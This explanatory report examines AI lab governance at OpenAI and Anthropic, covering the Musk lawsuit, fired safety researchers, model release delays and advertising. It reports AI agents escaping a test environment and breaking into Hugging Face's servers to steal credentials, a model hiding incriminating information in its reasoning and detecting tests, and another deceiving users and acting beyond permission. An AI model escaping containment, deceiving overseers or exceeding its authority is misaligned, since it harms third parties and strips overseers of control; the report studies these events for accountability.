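The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Free Press Journal reported that the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

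The verdict supports the account of Altman and other co-founders, who said, according to PBS, that Musk had known of their plans all along. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether those plans betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested he would have difficulty, Fortune (2026) reported, because his deadline to sue depended on a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

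Musk had more at stake in the lawsuit than his donation, because his own AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival. Musk denied this. His opponents had at least as much to lose, since a defeat could have disrupted OpenAI's restructuring and its plans to sell shares to the public.

Altman's financial interest is harder to determine. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about its investigation into nonprofits that invest in startups and other companies. It was examining whether these investments artificially raise the value of other businesses in which an executive or board member may hold an interest. If they do, someone without shares in a lab could still profit from the lab's decisions,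 though the investigation alone does not show that anyone has.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

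An OpenAI spokesperson said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

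Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, added that OpenAI was still working out its policies for such investigations while this one was under way.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

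Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of dangerous behavior. Some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read. The letter states that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and coordinated with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

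All three denied being the source of a news story about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the story had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to jointly limit such techniques.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), reports emerged later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. This would explain why OpenAI became suspicious, but it does not show what the researchers shared. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

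Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people in less awkward jobs. Knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who committed similar violations would help to settle this. In a letter of October 29, twenty House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

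In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the document he had shared contained nothing sensitive and that managers had been angered by a memo he sent the board about weak security. However, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 for tools to pace AI development, so voicing concern about the speed of AI was not rare there.

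The three researchers had reputations to protect in a small field. OpenAI was preparing a share sale and had just suffered an embarrassing breach. The researchers' account is easier to check because it names particular events, and OpenAI could rebut it if it were false. But OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, so its silence does not prove the researchers right.

The three researchers addressed their letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies responsible for safety. These bodies depend on employees to tell them about dangers, and the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals weakened the SSC's oversight, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside auditors, but it has since named METR among its first embedded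 evaluators.

### Complaints about product priorities

The House Democrats' letter also alleges that OpenAI put its release schedule first. Months before the Hugging Face breach, the lawmakers wrote, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so it is a secondhand account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, OpenAI's managers accepted a safety risk to save time at a company whose directors may consider only the mission on safety issues.

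Employees made a similar complaint about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Press Herald (2024), drawing on The Washington Post, reported that company leaders sped through safety testing and went ahead with the launch despite staff concerns about the timing. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was "stressful for our teams".

Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned that same month. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Brockman replied in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* by pointing to OpenAI's early work on assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks and on preparing to deploy them safely. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But someone who believed his complaint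 would also have been likely to move there, so his new job neither confirms nor discredits it.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. When he left, the company's exit terms threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares unless they promised never to criticize it. He refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the threat. In August 2024, he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks. He had been worried before the 2023 crisis, and the loss of three safety-focused directors confirmed his fears. His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have misjudged the company.

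Those exit terms also make it hard to tell whether employees who kept quiet before 2024 were content or were protecting their shares. Whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Chuck Grassley (2024).

KFGO reported that a researcher resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, writing of "a potential for manipulating users". The same week, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The researcher's complaint concerned a plan that OpenAI had announced, but the executive's case is harder to judge because it depends on a private personnel dispute.

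Some complaints concern OpenAI's research more than its products. When the economist Tom Cunningham left, he told colleagues that his team was becoming an "advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

At least for complaints about monitoring, the Hugging Face breach has weakened skeptics' reply that these warnings were mostly about harms that hadn't happened. That reply was stronger in 2024, when Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying".

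Staff at other labs have made similar complaints. Current and former employees of Google DeepMind, which belongs to a conventional company, joined OpenAI staff in a 2024 open letter warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that senior employees left xAI and Anthropic in the same week of February 2026 as the OpenAI researcher. One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

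Counting such complaints would be a poor way to compare labs. A lab that advertises a mission attracts people who care about it, and they are more likely to feel betrayed and say so publicly when a product seems to violate it. A conventional lab could make worse decisions and draw fewer complaints because its employees never expected better.

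## Decisions to release, delay or restrict a model

Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back models they could have sold, and several of these decisions seem to have given up revenue, speed or market share. Judging whether the labs' structure influenced them requires knowing who made each decision and what else might explain it.

### The committee's two delays

The only confirmed cases of the OpenAI Foundation using its power over releases come from sworn testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. The committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

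His testimony is better evidence than the committee's legal powers alone, because it suggests that managers complied. But OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee made these requests or why. Managers may have gone along because they respect the committee, or because it never asked for anything they minded. For example, it may have asked only for a week to finish a test, which costs a lab almost nothing compared with the billions of dollars it could lose from a three-month delay. Both requests came before the trial, so neither can be among the delays OpenAI announced in the summer and autumn of 2026.

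In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. It had already delayed the release once. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. The model came out less than a month later. The delay cost little revenue because OpenAI was giving the model away. Nobody has said whether the SSC asked for the delay.

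### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the tests. On June 27, they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these evaluations. Not For Private Gain concludes from this record that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack.

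The campaign opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and warnings look clearer in hindsight, but much of its account relies on OpenAI's own reports. Greg Brockman also conceded part of the point in *The Defender's Window*, writing that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, but staff dealing with a technical problem decided to continue. The rule has little effect if such decisions never reach the directors. Nobody has disclosed whether the SSC knew about the earlier warnings. When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack, it said it would take its findings to the SSC and to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that applies its safety framework. A few days later, it said it was coordinating its review with the SSC and outside advisers, according to ITPro's *Hugging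 Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but this harm happened during testing, and OpenAI had never released at least one of the models. European regulators may have a similar problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that it was unsettled whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents applied, because OpenAI said it had never placed the model behind the intrusion on the market. The SSC also has a wider right to approve safety actions, but it can use that right only if someone tells it about them.

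OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defense and to publish the details of the attack. Members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions and received a partial answer. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the rest "deeply concerning". California has since sued over the incident.

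OpenAI did not choose the losses from this incident. If anything, its choice to resume testing on July 7 put speed ahead of caution. Its next actions are better evidence of its priorities.

### Slowing Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

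OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Selected organizations got it first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

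The framework prompted the slowdown but gave little guidance on how to end it. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and had promised another update before any model became critical, so it had never written down which safeguards a critical model would need. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI improvised them. OpenAI had already dissolved the team that owned the framework in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the document and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient two weeks later, so it set the standard and decided that its own product met it within a month.

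It is also unclear how strictly OpenAI followed the framework's existing text. Not For Private Gain interprets the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop further development once a model is critical, but OpenAI paused only some work and continued the rest.

In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, and it mostly covers models that outsiders can use, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. California can fine OpenAI for violating this newer, weaker document. The rule behind the Astra slowdown, to stop developing a critical model, appears only in the Preparedness Framework. It counts in OpenAI's favor that it acted on a promise that California's law did not require it to keep, but OpenAI could also drop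 that promise more easily.

OpenAI had evidence that supported releasing Astra. In tests of whether models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models had the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

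The newsletter Transformer drew a bleaker conclusion from OpenAI's safety report. Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could hide incriminating information in its visible reasoning. It was also unusually good at recognizing tests. The perfect score is less reassuring as a result, because a model may behave well only because it has detected a test.

The slowdown was especially costly for OpenAI because it was already behind Anthropic in revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion that August, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). But a second breach could have ruined OpenAI's planned share sale. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause, though he also thought OpenAI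 was making a legitimate effort.

Fear of the government could be another explanation. On June 12, the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, lawmakers warned that such uncertainty might lead developers to delay releases. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra without being asked. That would be sensible for any company, whatever its charter, after a rival had just lost permission to sell its best products.

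### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It did worse in both respects than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

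This decision looks more deliberate than the August slowdown, because no new breach prompted it. It seems to have been based on an internal standard for alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of Astra and similar models, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds mainly concern dangerous abilities, so a company that wanted to release the model could probably have argued that the framework allowed it.

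Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI still had something new to sell when it cancelled the model, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and two other GPT-6 models had come out the week before. Its caution left it without its best available product for perhaps a month or two, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

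Customers were also unlikely to want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so an ordinary software company might withdraw such a product to avoid complaints and lawsuits. The developer Manton Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, noticed that the news came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and presumed that the company had timed it to lower expectations. That would explain the timing of the news, but not why OpenAI shelved the model. He also thought the news would disappoint people who had switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, so the delay carried a competitive risk.

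OpenAI's managers appear to have made the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 themselves. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". He objects that a private company should not decide whether the public is exposed to a dangerous product.

### Anthropic's first Claude

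Anthropic made its best-known costly decision before most of its mission-driven structure was in place. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best ones already available had narrowed.

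If Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT came out, Claude might have become the household name. The company could not have known this, because almost nobody expected a chatbot to attract so many users so quickly. Anthropic was also only about a year old and had few staff to run a consumer product. The account of this decision comes from Anthropic itself, and it appeared after ChatGPT's success had made holding back look like a much greater sacrifice.

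Anthropic's founders made this choice in 2022, before the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the company's safety framework existed. The public benefit charter was in place, but it allowed them to wait without requiring it.

Google, a conventionally structured rival, also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released widely. After ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff that the company had to be more careful than a startup because of the risk to its reputation, as CNBC reported in *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022). OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, had moved first, so the companies' levels of caution in 2022 did not correspond to their legal structures.

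### Mythos for a few and Fable for everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then to about 40 other organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By June, about 150 organizations had access.

That month Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Since then, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and organizations working in those fields have to apply for it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the latest versions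 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For about two months, Anthropic gave up most of the potential sales of its strongest model. It presumably still loses some customers because Fable's safeguards block their legitimate work. The cost is hard to estimate because a lab short of computing power has a reason to ration its largest model anyway, and the partners were among the world's richest technology companies. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also publicizes its abilities. Anthropic could have had these motives and still been concerned about hacking, as any large software company would be.

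The administration imposed the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic, so the sales lost then are not evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

OpenAI did much the same with Astra five months after Mythos Preview. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the resemblance. Giving defenders early access may be becoming normal practice for models that can hack. If so, readers will soon be able to infer little about any one lab from it.

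### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic used to commit to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed this commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

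The argument against one lab pausing alone has some force. Demand for AI would remain, so customers and researchers can move to the lab's competitors. If those competitors are less careful, the pause shifts influence towards them. If Anthropic paused, it would also lose its credibility with governments and its ability to test safety methods on the most advanced models.

How much a lab achieves by pausing alone depends on its position in the race. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman implies that a pause by the lab in second place would help, because the leader could then slow down without being overtaken. Pausing alone is most clearly futile for a leader with a reckless rival close behind.

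OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was a small test of Anthropic's argument that if one lab slows down, others will carry on. Anthropic did carry on. A week after OpenAI announced the slowdown, Anthropic said in a report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But OpenAI did not lose its place. When it released Astra a few weeks later, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. It seems that a lab can survive a short pause, although none has tried a long one.

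The larger problem is that a lab can make this argument at almost any time, since a less careful competitor will nearly always exist. The old commitment was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping was expensive. OpenAI's framework has had a similar but milder exception since April 2025, when the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

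Under the policy then in force, Anthropic's managers needed the board's approval to make the change, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees did not prevent the change, either because they agreed with the argument for it or because their consulting role gave them no veto. They can still block a release whose risk report relies heavily on the danger from other labs' models.

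Critics have treated the February decision as a broken promise. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped commitment. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

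Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the charge. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Holding all these positions is consistent if one accepts the argument from futility, but it will alarm anyone who rejects that argument.

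The statement is weaker evidence of how Anthropic compares with its rivals. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different objections. A company can also be unsafe but still safer than its competitors.

Amodei argues that the law should slow every lab at once, though he opposes a general pause. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

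These proposals fit the argument from futility, since a rule that applies to everyone would not give the lead to less careful labs. They also require nothing of Anthropic until they become law. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from accepting evaluators embedded in the lab. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies asking for them. Large labs can afford compliance better than small ones, but a company interested only in protecting its position would be taking a risk by giving the government power to stop it from training models.

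### Similar findings at Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. The incidents differed in seriousness. *Not For Private Gain* traces Anthropic's and Meta's to testing environments that a third-party vendor had misconfigured, while OpenAI's models had broken out of theirs.

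OpenAI paused part of its training, while Anthropic said it did not need to. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, about ten weeks after news of its incident. On this evidence, Anthropic behaved more like Meta, a conventional rival, than like OpenAI, the other mission-driven lab. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had caused the most damage and was under the most pressure.

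Anthropic may have had just as much to worry about. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts may partly reflect how much the institute tested each model.

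Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each found that a new model (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) might give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon. None of the labs was certain, and all three released their models with additional safeguards. Google, a conventional company, did this under a safety framework it had written voluntarily.

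xAI acted differently that summer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published safety report, and researchers at rival labs criticized it in public, as TechCrunch described in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). The critics worked for competitors, but anyone could check whether a report existed. If one compares Anthropic with xAI, mission-driven labs look much more careful. If one compares it with Google, they look about the same.

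### How many of the decisions were costly

The table leaves out the Hugging Face incident and the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment, since neither was a decision to hold anything back.

| Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | What the lab gave up | Other possible motives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude held back, 2022 | Anthropic's founders | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Small staff, unproven demand |
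| Two model delays, by May 2026 | The SSC | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Mythos restricted, April 2026 | Anthropic's management | About two months of general sales | Scarce computing power, publicity |
| Astra slowed, August 2026 | OpenAI's management | Weeks of training and sales | Fear of another breach, staff departures, government action |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | OpenAI's management | An October release | Customers' need for reliable agents |

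Four of these decisions pass the basic test for being costly. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest case, because the company had a more capable product nearly ready and was under less immediate pressure than in August. None of the four clearly passes the stricter test, which requires a conventional rival in the same position to choose differently. Google also held back its chatbot in 2022, and Meta's incident was too unlike OpenAI's to show what a conventional company would have done with Astra.

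Ordinary managers or founders seem to have made all four choices. The SSC made only the two requests, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they burdened the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and nothing public suggests they have ever stopped a release.

OpenAI's managers may still have held models back because they expected the SSC to halt their release. Kolter's account of getting his way without pushback fits this explanation. So does the fact that managers became more cautious after the restructuring, though they also became more cautious after a major breach.

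The list is probably also biased. A lab that markets itself as responsible has a reason to announce that it has held a model back, while Google or Meta could cancel one and say nothing. OpenAI could resolve part of the uncertainty by publishing the dates and lengths of the two delays that the SSC requested, and the reasons for them. If the committee held back a finished model for months against managers' wishes, that would be the best evidence so far that a lab's structure changed what it released.

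## Free access and how it is paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat wide access to AI as part of their mission, but they pay for free use in different ways. OpenAI shows ads to people who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest subscription. Anthropic shows no ads in Claude and relies on businesses and subscribers to cover the cost. Both labs also plan to give away stock worth many billions of dollars, which could benefit people who never use either product.

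### Advertising in ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents advertising as a way to serve the mission, because the income would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying.

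OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 with logged-in adults. By August 11, it had also launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026) reported the next expansion nine days later.

OpenAI runs the ads on separate systems from the chat model, labels them and normally places them below the answer. Advertisers cannot alter answers or read conversations, and learn only totals such as the number of clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whose age its software judges to be under 18. It also does not show ads near conversations about health or politics. It explains these rules to users in *Ads in ChatGPT*.

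By default, the chat model does not receive the ads, but the ad system uses the conversation to choose them. Asking for help choosing a mattress may affect which ad appears next to the answer, as Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains. If the user allows personalization, past chats and saved memories can also affect which ad appears. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

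Free users can refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI has already loosened some of its original advertising arrangements. In February, when several ads suited a conversation, it put the most relevant one first. Now it also considers how much each advertiser bids. It is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and people who have not logged in can see ads too. None of this breaks OpenAI's stated principles, and it said from the start that it would add new formats and ways of buying ads. But it also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Native ads usually resemble the material around them, which would make it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to separate ads clearly from answers.

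### How much the ads earn

OpenAI opened a self-service tool for advertisers in May, and small and medium-sized businesses now account for a significant part of its ad sales, Axios (2026) reported. By August 31, ads were available in more than 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was about a fortieth of OpenAI's total revenue.

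In early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher pace may not last.

OpenAI has told investors to expect far more. It forecast ad revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $100 billion for 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). It will probably fall well short of the 2026 forecast. The total for the year will be a little under $1 billion if sales grew steadily between the published figures and the December pace lasts all month.

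### Why Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains the company's decision to keep ads out of Claude with the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into likely causes, such as stress or habits. An assistant with ads might also look for a chance to sell something, and the user could not easily tell whether a recommendation was meant to help them or to make a sale.

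Ads in a separate box, like ChatGPT's, avoid some of this problem. Anthropic objects that they give a company a reason to keep people using the product longer, when the most useful answer may be short. It also argues that ad incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI's changes since February fit that prediction so far, though they are modest.

Anthropic wrote that Claude "will remain ad-free", but also that it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. The public benefit named in its charter does not mention advertising, so the company could start selling ads without changing its stated purpose.

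Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in Anthropic's prospectus of an ad-supported version of Claude or of sponsored answers. Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and usage fees. Rijo adds that the company still has close ties to advertising. Google and Amazon, two of the world's largest sellers of ads, are its biggest suppliers of computing power and own stakes in it.

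Refusing to run ads has cost Anthropic little so far, because most of its business is elsewhere. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cited a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's ad revenue in December was running at $3 billion a year. If Claude earned as much relative to its American audience, it would make about $440 million a year, or $110 million a quarter. That is roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

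This could change. If OpenAI's ad business reached $100 billion, the same proportion would be worth almost $15 billion a year to Anthropic. Anthropic also has not yet had to keep its promise while short of money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

Being free of ads is also a selling point. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign attacking ads in chatbots, and PPC Land described its approach as more like consumer marketing than the usual promotion of business software. Anthropic gave up some revenue by not running ads, so the decision passes the basic test for a costly decision, but only barely, since it also gave the company something to advertise.

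### Google's and Meta's assistants

Google and Meta, whose existing ad businesses can support free assistants, have also begun to connect their AI products to advertising. Google began placing ads in the AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024, and The Information reported that Google had also taken steps to sell ads in its chatbot. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so it can profit from conversations that contain no ads.

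| Assistant | What mainly pays for free use | Role of advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
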